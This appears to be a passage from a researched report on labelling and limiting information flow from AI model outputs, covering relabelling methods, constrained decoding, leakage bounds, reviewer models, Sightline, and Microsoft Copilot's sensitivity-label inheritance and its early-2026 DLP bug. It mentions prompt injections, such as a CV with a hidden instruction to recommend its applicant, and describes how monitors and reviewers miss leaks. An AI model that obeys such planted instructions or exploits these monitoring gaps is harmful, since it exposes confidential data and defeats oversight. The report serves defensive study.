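5. The model writes a new answer from S alone. The system discards the draft and gives the new answer the label of S.

The test in step 3 uses *perplexity* (PPL), which is higher the more a text surprises the model. The system accepts the lower label if perplexity rises by no more than a chosen tolerance λ:

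PPL(y | x, S) − PPL(y | x, C) ≤ λ

If the draft asks for a table for six and the set menu, the model would be just as likely to write it without the merger memo, so the system can ignore the memo when labelling the draft. It can't ignore the travel list, which contains the six names, so the draft is Internal rather than Public. A draft asking for a table for eight stays Restricted because only the memo mentions the other two guests.

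Step 5 provides the security. If the system wrongly classifies the memo as unimportant, the new answer may be worse, but its text can't draw on the memo. This holds even if a document contains a prompt injection.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models from 2023. In one test, each of 14 invented documents had its own label, which gave 16,384 possible combinations of labels. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions. When the researchers asked the models to name the documents they used, the smaller model was right for 2% of questions and the larger for 13%.

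Real news articles were harder. A lower label was possible for 647 questions, and the smaller model found it for 57% of them. In 23% of the cases where it lowered a label, it had left out an article that the answer needed. A third test used conversations with an agent that had used search tools. The method lowered the label in 17 or 19 of the 20 cases where this was possible, depending on the model. The rewritten answers were about as close to the reference answers as the drafts were.

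The labels in the news and agent tests marked whether a source was trustworthy, not whether it was secret. The procedure is the same for both, but the tests didn't measure how often it would help with confidential business documents. The best value of λ also differed between the datasets. The method needs only a few extra model runs if the labels form a short ranking, but the number can grow exponentially if each document has its own unranked label.

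### What the choice of label reveals

The rewritten answer contains nothing from the memo, but the system reads the memo before deciding whether to leave it out, so that decision can leak information about the memo.

Suppose an employee who isn't allowed to see the memo asks whether the company is discussing a merger with a rival called Acme. If the memo doesn't mention Acme, the draft reports no sign of such talks. That draft would have been just as likely without the memo, so the system labels it Internal and delivers it. If the memo names Acme, the draft confirms the talks and its label stays Restricted. The system then blocks it, and the employee can infer from the refusal that the talks are happening.

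Siddiqui and colleagues' guarantee covers the text of the answer but not this choice. The leak matters little if the person asking may read every source and only wants to forward the result. For anyone else, the system should never retrieve the memo. The researchers note that if the system knows the required label in advance, it can skip the search and retrieve only documents that the label covers. The choice then depends on the recipient and reveals nothing about the memo. Their method is therefore most useful when it is not yet known who will read the output, as with a saved answer or an email that someone may forward.

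### Answers in a fixed form

Sometimes the output does need a restricted fact, such as the number of people in a booking for eight. In Costa and colleagues' FIDES, the isolated model that summarises hidden documents can instead answer in a form the planner specifies, such as a number from 1 to 20. At each step, *constrained decoding* lets the model choose only tokens that fit this form, so even a memo with hidden instructions can't make the model write a sentence about the merger.

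FIDES records an output's form as part of its label. A yes-or-no answer from Restricted data gets the label (Restricted, yes/no), and a paragraph from the same data gets (Restricted, text). A policy can allow the release of the yes-or-no answer and block the paragraph. If the system combines the two, the result is labeled as text, the form that can hold more information.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an agent to look for a meeting request in three emails and add any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model first answers yes or no, and the planner uses that answer to decide what to do next. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into a variable, which goes to the calendar without the planner reading it.

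Constrained decoding reliably limits the form of an answer because ordinary software enforces the limit. But Costa and colleagues left it out of their AgentDojo experiments because most of the tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how many real tasks such short answers would unblock.

### Twenty questions

*Quantitative information flow* measures how many bits an output reveals about a secret. If X is the secret and the output Z has k possible values, then:

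I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ k

The first inequality holds because H(Z|X) can't be negative. The second holds because uncertainty about k possible values is greatest when all are equally likely, when it equals log₂ k bits. A yes-or-no answer therefore reveals at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a whole number from 1 to 20 reveals at most about 4.3 bits. A free paragraph of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could reveal up to about 1,560 bits.

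A series of t yes-or-no answers has 2ᵗ possible outcomes, so it can reveal up to t bits, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Suppose a company has 1,048,576 customers, and one of them has reported the company to a regulator. Someone asks whether that customer is in the first half of the list, and the answer leaves 524,288 candidates. Each further answer can halve the remaining group, so twenty answers are enough to identify the customer, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

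A rule that limits each answer to one bit would allow every one of these answers, so the limit has to apply to the whole series. The series includes answers from other sessions and answers that colleagues might pool, much as a statistical office adds up privacy losses. With a limit of ten answers, the halving strategy would still leave 1,024 candidates.

Refusals can also reveal information. If the system can answer yes, no or "I can't tell you", each reply has three possible values and can reveal up to 1.58 bits. Twenty replies could distinguish about 3.5 billion cases.

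### When one bit is the whole secret

Revealing only a few bits can still do great harm. If the secret is whether the merger is on, one yes-or-no answer reveals all of it. The answer is no less damaging when it carries less than one bit of information on average. For example, if outsiders think the merger has a 5% chance, their uncertainty is only about 0.29 bits.

Average leakage can also obscure the chance that a single guess reveals the whole secret. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a rule that lets a program reveal only whether a secret equals a given value, though enough of these tests can reveal the secret itself. For a random four-digit PIN, the first guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, but it has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing the entire PIN. Limiting the number of attempts is a more natural protection than limiting the number of bits revealed.

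A bit limit is therefore useful against slow extraction from a large store, where no single answer matters much. It must be combined with a list of specific facts that may not leave in any form, such as the existence of the merger. The number of guests passes both checks when it goes to the restaurant, but fails the second when it goes to a colleague who has the travel list and can work out that two outsiders are coming.

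### Review by people and models

A reviewer has to make that distinction, because rules about an output's form or the number of bits it carries can't. Besides seeing the output, the reviewer needs to know who will receive it, what the recipients already have and which facts need protection.

The evidence on human reviewers comes mostly from related tasks. The two doctors who summarised hospital records leaked little, which suggests that experts can do well on a narrow task with a clear rule. Routine approval is less reassuring, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats people as a weak link partly because they may not understand what they are permitting. The high approval rate among users of Anthropic's coding assistant doesn't show how often they approve something they shouldn't, since most of the requests may be harmless.

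Model reviewers can fail completely, as Clio's privacy grader did with the summaries in *Cliopatra*. *GIF* tested whether such reviewers do better with less to read. Its method estimates which passages most influenced an agent's proposed action. A second model then reads the user's task, the action and up to three of those passages, and allows or denies the action. Across three benchmarks, including one on privacy leaks, these reviewers scored between 97% and 122% of what the same models scored after reading the agent's whole log, and the weakest model gained the most.

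Finding the relevant passages was harder for privacy leaks than for prompt injections. In a separate test, the researchers scored each run by how much private or injected text was among its 50 most influential tokens, then compared runs that broke the rules with runs that didn't. The run that broke the rules scored higher about 91% of the time for prompt injections and 75% of the time for privacy leaks. Guessing would give 50%. The scoring also required knowing in advance which text was private, information a real system often wouldn't have.

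Small error rates matter when there are many outputs. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 outputs a month, 100 of which contain a leak. A reviewer who catches 90% of leaks and blocks 5% of harmless outputs lets 10 leaks through and blocks 495 harmless outputs. Most blocked outputs are then harmless, which will tempt staff to override the reviewer. A company can measure both rates for its own reviewers by hiding known leaks among the outputs they check.

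### Graded labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries from each source. For the booking, the estimate might be high for the menu, low for the travel list and close to zero for the memo. A policy could allow the release of any output whose estimate for the memo was below a set limit.

*GIF* produces numbers of this kind by estimating how much the model's output would shift if the embedding of a passage changed slightly. In its example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant, and the estimated flow into the recommendation is 82 bits from that instruction and 27 from the employer's hiring criteria. But these bits measure how well the output would reveal a small random change to the passage's embedding, not how much a reader learns about a fact in the passage.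 Also, the proof that the method doesn't underestimate the flow holds only as the changes shrink toward zero.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that measures like this can miss a decisive source. The measured effect shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the model's chosen token. If the memo makes the model 99.99% certain to write "cancelled", that factor is 0.0001, so the memo looks irrelevant because its influence is so strong. Such high confidence is common, with p above 99% for one in five outputs of the Qwen3-8B model.

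Removing a source and measuring the change in the output fails when two memos contain the same fact. Removing either one changes nothing, so both appear unused. The method of Siddiqui and colleagues avoids this if the memos have the same label, because it removes them together.

Sightline instead measures *attention*, the mechanism by which a model passes information from one token to another. A model can attend to an input without using it, so Xu and colleagues train a classifier on labelled examples to tell the difference. They then set a threshold that limits missed flows. With α as the acceptable miss rate, they take one input that did affect the output from each of n groups of programs, sort the scores and use the k-th lowest as the threshold:

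k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

With 999 groups and α = 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. An input that matters in a new program has at most a 1% chance of scoring below it, if the new program resembles the ones used to set the threshold.

On programs it had not seen, Sightline missed about 1% of the inputs that mattered and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs were unused, so out of 1,000 inputs it would correctly clear about 57 to 85 and wrongly clear about nine. A company might accept that error rate for routine meeting notes, but would be unlikely to accept it for a merger memo.

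Before trusting graded labels, a company would need to measure the miss rate on its own documents, and separately on its most sensitive ones, because a low average can hide frequent misses on a rare kind of secret. It would also need to test inputs designed to evade the measure, since these won't resemble the calibration examples. Small risks also add up over a long task or an agent's many messages. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of losing a necessary label, the chance of losing at least one is about 18%.

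It is hardest to measure whether the number reflects what a reader can learn. Xu and colleagues count an input as used only if the output visibly reflects it, which leaves out facts that a reader could infer from subtle changes in routine wording. The two-group experiment suggested for mosaic claims could test this directly by giving the output to only one group.

Until such tests exist, it is safer to use the estimates to choose which documents to leave out. If Sightline estimates that the memo did not affect the booking, the system can rewrite the booking without the memo, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. A wrong estimate would then put the wrong number of guests in the booking, but it would not expose the merger.

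## How do workplace products label what their assistants write?

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, passed 30 million paid seats in 2026, according to company posts collected in Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Its labelling rules therefore probably affect far more derived outputs than FIDES or Flowsh will. Copilot applies a simple form of the highest-label rule, based on which labelled files it drew on, without estimating how much each one affected the text.

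### One label wins

An administrator creates a firm's sensitivity labels in Purview, Microsoft's data-protection service, and gives each one a priority number. When Copilot writes something new from several labelled files, Microsoft gives it the highest-priority label among those files, along with that label's protection settings, which may include a footer or encryption that limits who can open the item.

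If Copilot adds text to a document that already has a label, the label inherited from the source replaces the existing one only if the inherited label is higher. The replacement happens even if a person chose the existing label by hand, which Microsoft notes is an exception to its usual automatic labelling.

Microsoft lets users replace an inherited label, or remove it if the firm doesn't require every item to have one. An office manager whose restaurant booking inherited a Restricted label could relabel it Public and send it. If the firm has kept the default setting, the manager would have to give a reason first. This rule determines who may lower an output's label but not what information may leave with the output. Users also get more practice at lowering labels when the inherited ones are often too high.

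Choosing a single label causes another problem when each label allows a reader the other excludes. Suppose a Finance label limits the sales forecast to Alice, Bob and Carol, and a higher-priority Personnel label limits the hiring plan to Bob, Carol and Dan. Copilot's summary of both gets the Personnel label, so Dan can read what it reveals about the forecast. Joining the labels would have limited the summary to Bob and Carol. Microsoft says that a higher priority usually means more restrictive permissions, but neither ranking works here, because putting Finance first would let Alice read what the summary reveals about the hiring plan.

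### What changed in July 2026

Copilot in Word has passed sensitivity labels from its sources to what it writes since early 2024, and Copilot in PowerPoint and Outlook later did the same. Microsoft announced in its release notes on 1 July 2026 that files Copilot generates also inherit labels, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026). Each file takes the highest sensitivity label in the data Copilot referred to. If Copilot can't apply the label before someone shares or stores the file, it notifies the user.

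Users can ignore that notice, so it may protect less than the older rule for adding text to an existing document. Under that rule, Copilot withholds the text if it can't apply the label.

Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested the new feature on invented data about an acquisition. Copilot turned a Highly Confidential conversation into a Word report, and the report had the same label although Kusenberg had never opened the label menu. This was a single test of an easy case, since the report deserved its label. Kusenberg points out that the label reflects where the information came from, not a new judgement of the content.

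At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft announced that users could create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in the Copilot app, and that each file would inherit labels from the start.

### A label on the screen

Answers in Copilot Chat are labeled differently from files. Copilot shows the label of each item it cites, and marks its latest response with the highest label among the data used in that chat. Microsoft says the purpose is to educate the user. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* states that labels "don't apply to prompts or responses directly".

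Suppose the Restricted merger memo contains the sentence "The two boards will approve the merger over dinner on Thursday." A director who is allowed to read the memo asks Copilot Chat what is happening on Thursday. The answer repeats the sentence and displays "Restricted". If the director then has Copilot turn the answer into a Word document, the document inherits the label. But if the director pastes the sentence into an email, the inheritance rule doesn't apply, because Copilot didn't create the email. The email will be Restricted only if the director labels it or another policy detects the content.

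A firm can close part of this gap with encryption. Purview separates the right to view a file from the right to extract text from it. If the director had only the right to view the memo, Copilot would link to it instead of summarising it.

### Where the label gets lost

The same sentence can lose its label before it reaches Copilot's answer. Suppose a colleague posts it as a message in a Teams workspace labelled Restricted. The message does not inherit the workspace's label, so when someone asks Copilot to catch them up, the answer includes the sentence but shows no label. A Word briefing based on that answer has no label to inherit, so it gets the firm's default label, perhaps General, or none. The same happens to text on the pages and lists of a labelled SharePoint site, where firms store shared documents.

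Microsoft planned to let administrators pass a workspace's label down to the files in its main document library, but cancelled the feature in January 2026, according to CloudScout (2026), which tracks the company's plans. Administrators can still give a library its own default label, which would protect the sentence in a new or edited file but not in a message.

Calendar entries are partly labelled. If the director puts the sentence in the body of a Restricted invitation to the dinner, the assistant labels its answer to a question about the agenda. But the label doesn't cover the date, time or recipients. A recipient could ask "Who is coming on Thursday?" and get eight unlabelled names, including the two outsiders from the other company, an answer that reveals much of what the sentence says.

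Labels from outside Microsoft 365 can disappear too. Microsoft warns that Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels or encryption on data that reaches it through connectors to other systems. Most such data has no labels, but reports in Power BI, Microsoft's data-analysis product, can. If the sentence appeared in a Restricted Power BI report, Copilot Chat could repeat it without the label.

Behaviour also varies between programs, and Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about some of it. Its training material for administrators lists Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, but not Excel, as the programs in which labels pass to new content. *Classify and protect Copilot content* explains that in Excel, Copilot's text takes the workbook's existing label. If the director has Copilot add the sentence to a General workbook, the sentence may therefore be labelled General. The July change covers files that Copilot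 generates, but doesn't clearly cover text it adds to an older workbook.

According to the same page, Outlook users choose a label by hand when they send Copilot's text, but according to the main guide, the text inherits its label automatically. The page also states that Copilot's replies in Teams follow the label of the meeting or chat, but two more detailed pages state that Copilot doesn't recognise those labels. The detailed pages are probably right, because they spell out the consequences: an answer drawn from a labelled chat shows no label and has none to pass on. A firm that relies on any of this should test each program with a labelled file.

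Channel Agent can label a reply correctly but still show it to the wrong people. It answers questions inside a Teams channel, where every member can read its replies. It checks whether the person asking has the right to extract text from a file, but not whether the other members may open it. If the director asks it about Thursday, it could post the sentence, correctly marked Restricted, where forty colleagues without access to the memo can read it. Microsoft warns the person who asks of this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off. But a firm can't stop people from copying the reply, or stop agents in other channels from using it. Liu's audience check would have kept the memo out of the conversation.

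### The Copilot Chat bug of early 2026

A firm can also use a *data loss prevention* (DLP) policy to block Copilot from reading material with certain labels, such as all emails and documents labelled Confidential. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a policy with a Confidential email about a made-up "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the content.

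On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails that such policies should have kept from it. On 3 February, Microsoft published advisory CW1226324, blaming a "code issue" that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed to work normally. HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries* reports that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. On 10 February, Microsoft said the rollout was still under way and that it expected to finish by the 24th.

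In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It conceded that the bug had kept Copilot, which is designed to exclude protected content, from behaving as intended.

The statement is plausible, because the emails were in the users' own folders. Turner adds in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Copilot could potentially read whole threads there, including other people's messages, but the user would normally have received those too. Even so, a firm may want to control copies of the emails as well as who can read them. A summary is a new copy that is easy to paste elsewhere, and Microsoft stores Copilot's responses in the user's mailbox.

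The bug broke the rule about what Copilot may read. The emails kept their labels, and Microsoft did not report a fault in how Copilot labelled its output. Copilot could therefore have labelled a summary "Confidential", as the inheritance rule requires, even though the firm had forbidden it to write that summary.

Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, argues that the labels, the policies and the assistant all belonged to one platform, so a single error made them all fail and customers had no independent way to notice. Freestone is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells a separate layer of controls, and such a layer could also have bugs. But the point about noticing is sound, because Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the bug affected, and Office365ITPros discovered that its own account was affected only after a reader's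 comment prompted it to check. A firm could test for the problem by placing a labelled email in each folder and regularly asking Copilot about it.

### Blocking catches up with labelling

By July 2026, Microsoft had extended these policies so that they could keep Copilot from processing labelled files in any storage location, according to a roadmap entry (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot also began to show a standard message when a policy restricts what it can use, which helps users tell a blocked answer from an incomplete one.

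When Copilot Cowork, which carries out long tasks across several programs, became generally available in June, its documents inherited the highest label among their sources. Firms could not yet use DLP policies to limit what it read, though a cautious firm would have wanted those limits in place first. Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) reports that DLP support arrived in November. For about five months, Cowork could therefore write summaries that a firm would have preferred to prevent, even if it labeled them correctly.

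Neither rule helps if nobody has labelled the merger memo, because Copilot can read it and its summary inherits no label. Microsoft plans a control that would exclude unlabelled files and emails from Cowork's answers if Purview has already classified them as sensitive, for example by their contents. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

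### Do embeddings and memories get a label?

Microsoft's main guide to Purview and Copilot explains how files, emails and chat responses are labelled, but doesn't mention labels for embeddings or stored memories. Copilot checks the user's access to the source before it returns any data. That check can protect a search index during normal use, even if its vectors have no labels, but not if someone steals the index.

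Microsoft's rule for custom agents is the closest it comes to labelling a whole store. An agent that an employee builds in Copilot Studio's agent builder inherits the highest label among its sources. A single Restricted memo makes the whole agent Restricted, unless the employee leaves the memo out.

Memory is becoming more important because of Autopilot, an always-on agent that Microsoft began releasing to early customers in November. It has its own identity and memory, watches Teams channels and follows up on emails. In the announcement, which Releasebot reprints, Microsoft describes how firms can limit Autopilot's access and audit its actions, but doesn't say whether a memory keeps the label of the email it came from. If it doesn't, information from a labeled email could end up in a later document without the label.

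Harvey's policy is to protect vectors like the documents they are made from, which achieves much of what a label would without attaching one. Cursor and CloudBees, however, treat vectors as less sensitive than the code they are made from.

Microsoft keeps some of the information needed to label a saved chat afterwards. Its audit log records which files Copilot opened during each exchange and what labels they had. An investigator could use the log to work out that a stored answer drew on a Restricted memo, even if the answer's text has since lost its label. The log would be less helpful if the sentence about the two boards came from a message in the Restricted workspace, because the message never had a label to record.
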